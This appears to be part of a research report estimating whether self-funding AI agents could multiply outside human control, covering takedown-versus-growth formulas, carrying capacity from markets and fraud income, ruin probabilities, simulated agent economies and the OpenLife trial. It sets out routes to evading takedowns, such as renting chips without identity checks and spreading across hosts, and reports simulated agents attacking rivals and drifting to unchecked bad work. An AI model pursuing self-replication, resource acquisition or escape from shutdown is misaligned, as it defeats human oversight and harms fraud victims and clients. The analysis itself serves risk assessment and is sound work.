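Unowned agents also avoid some costs that firms pay. They file no tax returns and employ no lawyers or accountants. Avoiding income tax gives them little advantage in a fully competitive market, because a firm that only breaks even has almost no profit to tax. Avoiding sales tax helps them more, but a 20% tax would raise the client's price for the owned agent's job only from $7 to $8.40, still well below the unowned agent's $12.15.

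Tax and compliance would have to add more than 74% to a firm's costs before the unowned agent became cheaper. If the surcharge were 1.05, that threshold would fall to 5%. An unowned agent might therefore compete well in a market where clients already pay in cryptocurrency, platforms rarely freeze accounts, and firms have heavy compliance costs.

An unowned agent could also take work that firms refuse because it is illegal or could damage their reputation. Without competition from owned agents, the price might stay high enough to cover the surcharge. But unowned agents can also copy themselves, and competition between them would push the price down to about $12 in the example, enough to cover their running costs but leave no surplus. People already doing this work could push the price lower still, since many of them have bank accounts.

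Computing could become more expensive as demand rises. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing can jump when developers learn to automate another kind of work, because the same chips have more uses. This would raise the limit on human wages, but it wouldn't give agents a surplus. If the running costs in the example doubled, the price would settle at $14 instead of $7, and clients would buy 4,600 jobs a week instead of 5,300. Owned agents would still only break even. The unowned agent would need $24.30 per job, so its disadvantage would grow from about $5 to about $10.

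An agent that owned its chips would benefit from the rise, because it could charge more for the same work or rent the chips out. But it would need space and electricity for them, and both usually require a contract with a legal person.

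## How fast self-funding agents could multiply, and how many could live

Until competition pushes prices down to cost, a self-funding agent can spend its surplus on copies of itself, and each copy may earn enough to pay for more. How fast the agents multiply depends on the size of the surplus, the price of a copy and how often someone shuts agents down. Their final number depends mainly on how much income they have to share.

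### The growth rate

The start-up cost of a copy is the money needed to set up a second agent and give it a reserve to live on. The takedown rate is the share of running agents that others shut down in a given period. Together with the surplus, they give the growth rate of the population:

growth rate per day = daily surplus / start-up cost − daily takedown rate

If a population grows at a steady rate, its doubling time is about 0.693 divided by that rate. Suppose an agent costs $20 a day to run and a copy costs $600, with $100 for setup and $500 for a reserve.

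| Daily income | Daily surplus | No takedowns | 1% taken down each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | $2 | Doubles in 208 days | Halves in 104 days |
| $40 | $20 | Doubles in 21 days | Doubles in 30 days |

Without takedowns, the second population grows ten times as fast as the first, even though it earns less than twice as much, because agents can pay for copies only with what they earn beyond their running costs.

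The formula assumes that agents pool their money. If 300 agents each have a surplus of $2 a day, they can buy one $600 copy every day. An agent that saves alone needs 300 days to buy its first copy, and at a takedown rate of 1% a day it has only a 5% chance of lasting that long.

A copy also starts without the original's clients. Claude Fable 5.2 spent about $156 for each sale in Andon Labs' trial. If a copy had to spend that much to win each of its first three customers, its start-up cost would rise to $1,068, and the population of agents with a $20 surplus each would double in 37 days instead of 21.

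### Outpacing takedowns

An agent that breaks even can keep itself running, but it has no surplus to pay for copies that replace agents taken down. Qu and colleagues hold that a population lasts only if copying outpaces takedowns, which means each agent's daily surplus must exceed the daily takedown rate multiplied by the cost of starting a copy. If a copy costs $600 to start and 1% of agents are taken down each day, the surplus must exceed $6, so an agent that costs $20 a day to run must earn more than $26. If 5% are taken down each day, it must earn more than $50.

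*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses similar mathematics for agents that get computing power by hacking. When agents work independently, the population grows only if each agent's chance of success is high enough, regardless of how many agents there are. When they share discoveries, a larger group succeeds more often, so there can be a threshold size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs 20% to replace its losses. The group would have to start with about 463 agents to grow. These numbers are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka do not know whether any real population is near such a threshold.

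A group of self-funding agents could also have a minimum size for a simpler reason, because its members may share fixed costs. Suppose each agent earns $40 a day and has $14 left after running costs and replacements for agents taken down. If the group also pays a person $280 a day to open accounts for all its agents, it needs at least 20 agents to cover the fee, and a smaller group would shrink.

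But large groups may also be easier to find. If 1% of agents were taken down each day, plus another percentage point for every 1,000 agents in the population, a population with a $20 surplus would stop growing at about 2,300 agents, however much work was available. Takedown rates for real agents do not seem to have been published, so this is the least certain part of the calculation.

### How many agents the income could support

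Carrying capacity is the largest number of agents that the available income can keep running:

carrying capacity = yearly income available / yearly cost per agent

An agent that costs $20 a day to run needs $7,300 a year, so $100 million a year would support about 13,700 agents. If the population lost 1% of its agents to takedowns each day, it would also have to pay for replacements. If that raised the daily cost to $26 per agent, the same income would support about 10,500.

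The table applies the formula, without takedowns, to two sources of income from earlier sections. The first is AgentMarketIndex's estimate of all spending by software on the services it lists, based on the 30 days to 2 December. The second is 5% of the business email fraud losses that the FBI recorded in 2025.

| Source of income | Per year | Agents at $20 a day | Agents at $1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
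| Services sold to software | $0.9 million | 125 | 2,500 |
| Illustrative market | $100 million | 13,700 | 274,000 |
| 5% of business email fraud | $152 million | 20,900 | 418,000 |

The market for services sold to software could therefore support only about 125 agents that each cost $20 a day to run, even if they took in all of its revenue and had no other costs.

METR (2024) was more optimistic about the agents' prospects in a post on rogue replication (AI agents multiplying outside human control). It had expected the agents to struggle for revenue, but concluded that no decisive barrier would stop them from reaching thousands or millions of "human-equivalents". It pointed out that capturing 5% of the market for business email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

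That income could easily support thousands of agents, but not millions. At $20 a day each, a million agents would cost $7.3 billion a year to run, more than a third of all the losses in the FBI's 2025 report. At $1 a day each, they would cost only $365 million. METR's human-equivalents measure how much work agents do rather than how many are running, so a smaller number of very productive agents might also qualify.

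These ceilings also cover all agents competing for the income, including those with owners. If companies' agents took 90% of the $100 million market, the rest could support only about 1,370 self-funding agents.

### What happens as the market fills

Growth slows long before the population reaches its ceiling, because each new agent leaves less work for the others. The usual formula for this is logistic growth:

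growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of agents, K is the carrying capacity and r is the growth rate in an empty market. At half of capacity, the population grows at half its initial rate. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) uses the same rule for births in a simulated population of agents.

The price example in the previous section follows this pattern. Each agent that entered cut every agent's weekly surplus by $4, from $860 with 50 agents to zero with 265. If each copy cost $600, 50 agents would be multiplying fast enough to double in about three days. With 250 agents, doubling would take seven weeks at the growth rate then, and there would not be enough work for 500 agents.

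Thin margins slow the growth of an agent population but do not necessarily reduce its final size. Suppose one agent enters a market that can support 13,700, and nobody takes agents down. Its descendants would fill half the market in about nine and a half months with an initial surplus of $20 a day, or in nearly eight years with $2 a day, but the population would end up the same size in both cases.

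A surplus of zero can therefore mean either that agents are barely viable or that the market is already full of agents that each just cover their costs. To tell which is true, a researcher would need to know the total income and the number of agents as well as the profit of each one.

The starting number of agents may not matter much either. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) simulated a world of artificial creatures that don't use language models. A population that began with 128 creatures peaked at 3,178, which was 79% of the peak for a population that began with 8,192. Changing the supply of resources had a much larger effect.

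### The parallel with fishing

Economists noticed a similar problem in fisheries that anyone could enter. H. Scott Gordon argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) that the natural resources of the sea "yield no economic rent", meaning no income beyond the cost of catching the fish.

*Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to his fieldwork on Prince Edward Island, Canada, in 1951. Catches had not risen in years, although the number of fishermen and traps had grown substantially. A newcomer considered only the average catch he could expect, not how much he would reduce everyone else's. Fishermen therefore kept joining until the average catch was worth no more than the cost of fishing.

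In the agent example, one owner who controlled the whole market would stop at about 132 agents, which would make a combined surplus of about $70,000 a week. Free entry would double that number and eliminate the surplus.

The agents correspond to the fishing boats, and clients' spending to the fish. As Parent and colleagues explain, the biologist Milner Schaefer later added logistic growth to Gordon's model, but he applied it to the fish, not the boats. Clients usually renew their budgets even if agents took all the money last month, so agents cannot deplete those budgets the way boats can deplete fish.

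If thousands of agents sent unsolicited offers, clients might start ignoring all of them, including the useful ones. Each new agent would then reduce the agents' total income as well as each agent's share of it, and the market could support fewer of them.

Cash reserves could also let the population exceed the number of agents the market can support. An agent with $500 that loses $2 a day can keep running for 250 days, so the excess could last for months.

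### When cheaper computing makes room for more agents

If the cost of an agent halves and total income stays the same, the carrying capacity doubles. But if competition passes the saving on to clients, the price of a job also halves, and total income may fall. The number of agents then depends on how many more jobs clients buy:

number of agents = jobs bought at the new price / jobs done per agent

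The table starts with the 13,700 agents above and halves both their costs and the price of their work.

| Change in jobs bought | Change in clients' spending | Agents supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | −50% | 13,700 |
| 41% more | −29% | 19,400 |
| Twice as many | None | 27,400 |
| Four times as many | Doubles | 54,800 |

If clients already buy as much work as they want, falling prices for that work cancel the whole gain in the number of agents from lower running costs. Clients in the previous section's example were already buying nearly that much, so halving an agent's weekly cost from $140 to $70 would lower the price of a job from $7 to $3.50 but raise the number of agents only from 265 to about 282.

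A better model could reduce the number of agents. Suppose an agent still costs $140 a week but can do 40 jobs instead of 20. The price again falls to $3.50 and clients buy 5,650 jobs a week, but about 141 agents can do them all. The population halves although it does more work than before.

Cheaper computing does the most to raise the number of agents that could live when their income does not depend on the price of work. A crypto speculator who would give an agent $1,000 would still give $1,000 if computing became cheaper, and a fraud victim would lose just as much. If the total income from such sources stayed the same, halving the running cost would double the number of agents it could support.

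### The chance of running out of money

Qu and colleagues expect agents to keep reserves against runs of bad days. If each day's result is independent of the others, a standard approximation for the chance that an agent ever runs out is

chance of ruin = exp(−2mx/s²)

Here x is the reserve, m is the average daily surplus and s is the daily spread (the standard deviation of the daily result). The table uses a spread of $40, which an agent paid in $50 jobs could easily have.

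| Average daily surplus | Chance of ruin with $500 | Reserve needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 29% | $1,840 |
| $5 | 4.4% | $740 |
| $10 | 0.2% | $370 |

Irregular income sharply raises the chance of ruin because the formula squares the spread. If the spread doubled to $80, the agent with a $10 surplus would have a 21% chance of ruin instead of 0.2%.

When the average surplus is zero, the formula gives a 100% chance of eventual ruin, though it may take a long time. A full market would therefore keep losing agents to bad luck. The survivors would need at least a small surplus to replace them, so the population would settle somewhat below its theoretical ceiling.

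The formula also assumes that the agent saves everything it earns. Suppose an agent with a $2 surplus buys a $600 copy whenever its balance reaches $1,100, which brings the balance back to $500. Each time it starts from $500, it has about a 76% chance of reaching $1,100 before going broke, so it makes about three copies on average.

Copying shortens the original agent's life but only slightly raises the chance that the agent and all its descendants eventually go broke, from 29% for an agent that never copies itself to about 31%.

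This calculation treats each copy's luck as independent, but copies would probably run on the same model and sell through the same websites. If one website banned them all, they could run out of money in the same month.

### Simulated economies

Several researchers have built small economies in which agents must earn enough to keep running. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 separate worlds, each with six agents and a limit of 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for each call to its language model. It could earn more by solving computer-security puzzles, but each world offered only three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

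In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents earned 944 units of energy from work, about a quarter of the roughly 3,840 they used. They lived mostly on their starting energy. The average agent lasted 11 days, slightly less than if it had done nothing and made no calls to its model.

At the agents' average rate of spending, solving the three daily puzzles would have supported about 14 agents, more than twice as many as lived in each world. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles in all 12 worlds, so a shortage of work was not the main problem.

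The agents sometimes gave or lent money to others that could not afford the next day's charge. Of these 34 transfers, 32 raised the recipient's balance enough to pay it. The transfers kept some agents running longer but added nothing to the group's income.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) reports better results for five small open-weight models that answered multiple-choice questions to earn energy. Larger models used more energy per token. When each agent acted in its own interest, the three smallest models earned 1.1 to 1.4 times the energy they used and survived all 30 rounds. The two larger models earned 0.4 to 0.55 times the energy they used, and both ran out in every run.

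Agents that earned 1.4 times their running costs would double in number about every 52 days if each copy cost as much as 30 days of running and none were taken down. But the simulation did not allow copying, and the researchers chose both the rewards and the energy charged per token. When they charged all five models the same amount per token, every model made a surplus.

Hansen and colleagues also cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to six. In the competitive version, the smallest models still earned more than they spent. This is weak evidence about carrying capacity, because six jobs were enough for each of the five agents to take one. When the researchers told agents to maximise the group's energy, the agents gave energy to the larger models that had run out. With 12 jobs per round, none of the five earned more than it spent, and two of the three smallest models ran out of energy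 in some runs, but with six jobs, two of the smallest models made a surplus.

Neither simulation let successful agents replace unsuccessful ones. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did, in markets of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose instructions were an altered copy of a profitable agent's.

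One market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. The other charged for every token agents wrote but paid for any answer, right or wrong. Token use fell by about half, and accuracy fell to 10%. Agents whose instructions led them to write less survived longer and left more copies. The agents were not deliberately cheating, because they did not know the payment rules.

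A growing population of agents could become much worse at its work in the same way if clients did not check the results. If clients checked and refused to pay for bad work, careless agents would go bankrupt too.

After 25 rounds, the average agent in the token market was still losing money. It received 100 units for each answer but spent 160 on tokens, which cost one unit each. The population stayed at 20 only because Pilgrim and colleagues gave every replacement a new balance of 1,000 units. In the accuracy market, selection turned the average agent's loss of about 215 units per round into a gain of about 70.

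Agents can also compete destructively for resources. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where they searched for energy and could spend 150 units of it to reproduce. When energy was scarce, some attacked competitors. Real agents might try to sabotage rivals, which would raise the losses in the growth formula even if no human shut any agents down.

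### Six agents on the real internet

All these simulations gave agents work they could start immediately. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) instead gave six agents $600 each and let them look for income on the real internet. None earned enough to sustain itself before its money ran out.

The researchers then began paying a $15-a-day allowance to keep the agents running. On day 85, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays for $5, the first money any of the six agents had earned outside an assigned task. Sami appears to be the agent behind the samiopenlife blog, whose reported $50 from an early client presumably came from an assigned task.

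Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' failure to support themselves on both the agents' software and the lack of ways for agents to earn money online. The researchers had removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and had told the agents they were artificial life. The agents then did more without being prompted, but they still weren't self-supporting.

The trial was not a controlled experiment, because the researchers kept changing the software, opened accounts for the agents and repaired failures. This help should have made earning easier, so the result is still discouraging. But six agents are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

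### Rapid spread against competition for chips

Writers on AI safety forums disagree about how far self-funding agents could spread. One essay describes a hypothetical freelance coding agent that starts with $50 and, once it has saved $150, gives $50 to a copy along with advice based on its mistakes. Within six months it has thousands of descendants, and so many compete for freelance jobs that their profit margins nearly disappear.

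If each copy starts with $50, an average surplus of $10 a day per agent would double the population about every three and a half days. But $50 is a small reserve. If that surplus typically varied by $40 around its average, an agent that kept all its earnings would still have a 54% chance of going broke. The essay also assumes that each copy can find clients right away, which the agents in real trials mostly failed to do.

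Sceptics reply that legitimate companies have far more money and chips, and would outbid these agents for computing. But the agents in the illustrative budget would need little hardware. Under the earlier assumptions about DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 500 H100 chips could serve 13,700 agents working at the pace of Anthropic's example session. One forum commenter reported renting 24 H100s without an identity check, enough for several hundred agents.

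A rise in the price of computing could still make agents unprofitable. An agent that earns $22 a day and spends $20, including $15 on inference, would lose its surplus if the price of inference rose 13%. An agent with the same costs that earns $40 could survive a doubling of that price. If every seller of the same work faced the higher price, they might be able to charge clients more. But if companies wanted the chips for something more valuable, such as drug research, the price of computing could rise without freelance clients being willing to pay any more.

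The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a small population could persist under either view if it earned enough to replace the agents it lost. Some forum writers think a population spread across many countries and hosts would be very hard to eliminate, because it could hire people to buy chips and run in small, separate groups. One of them adds that this does not mean the agents could get even 5% of the world's AI chips. Another, who tried to work out a timeline for such a population, put the limit at a few million agents. Their opponents mostly doubt that the agents could keep up with well-funded companies, and expect larger groups to be easier to detect.
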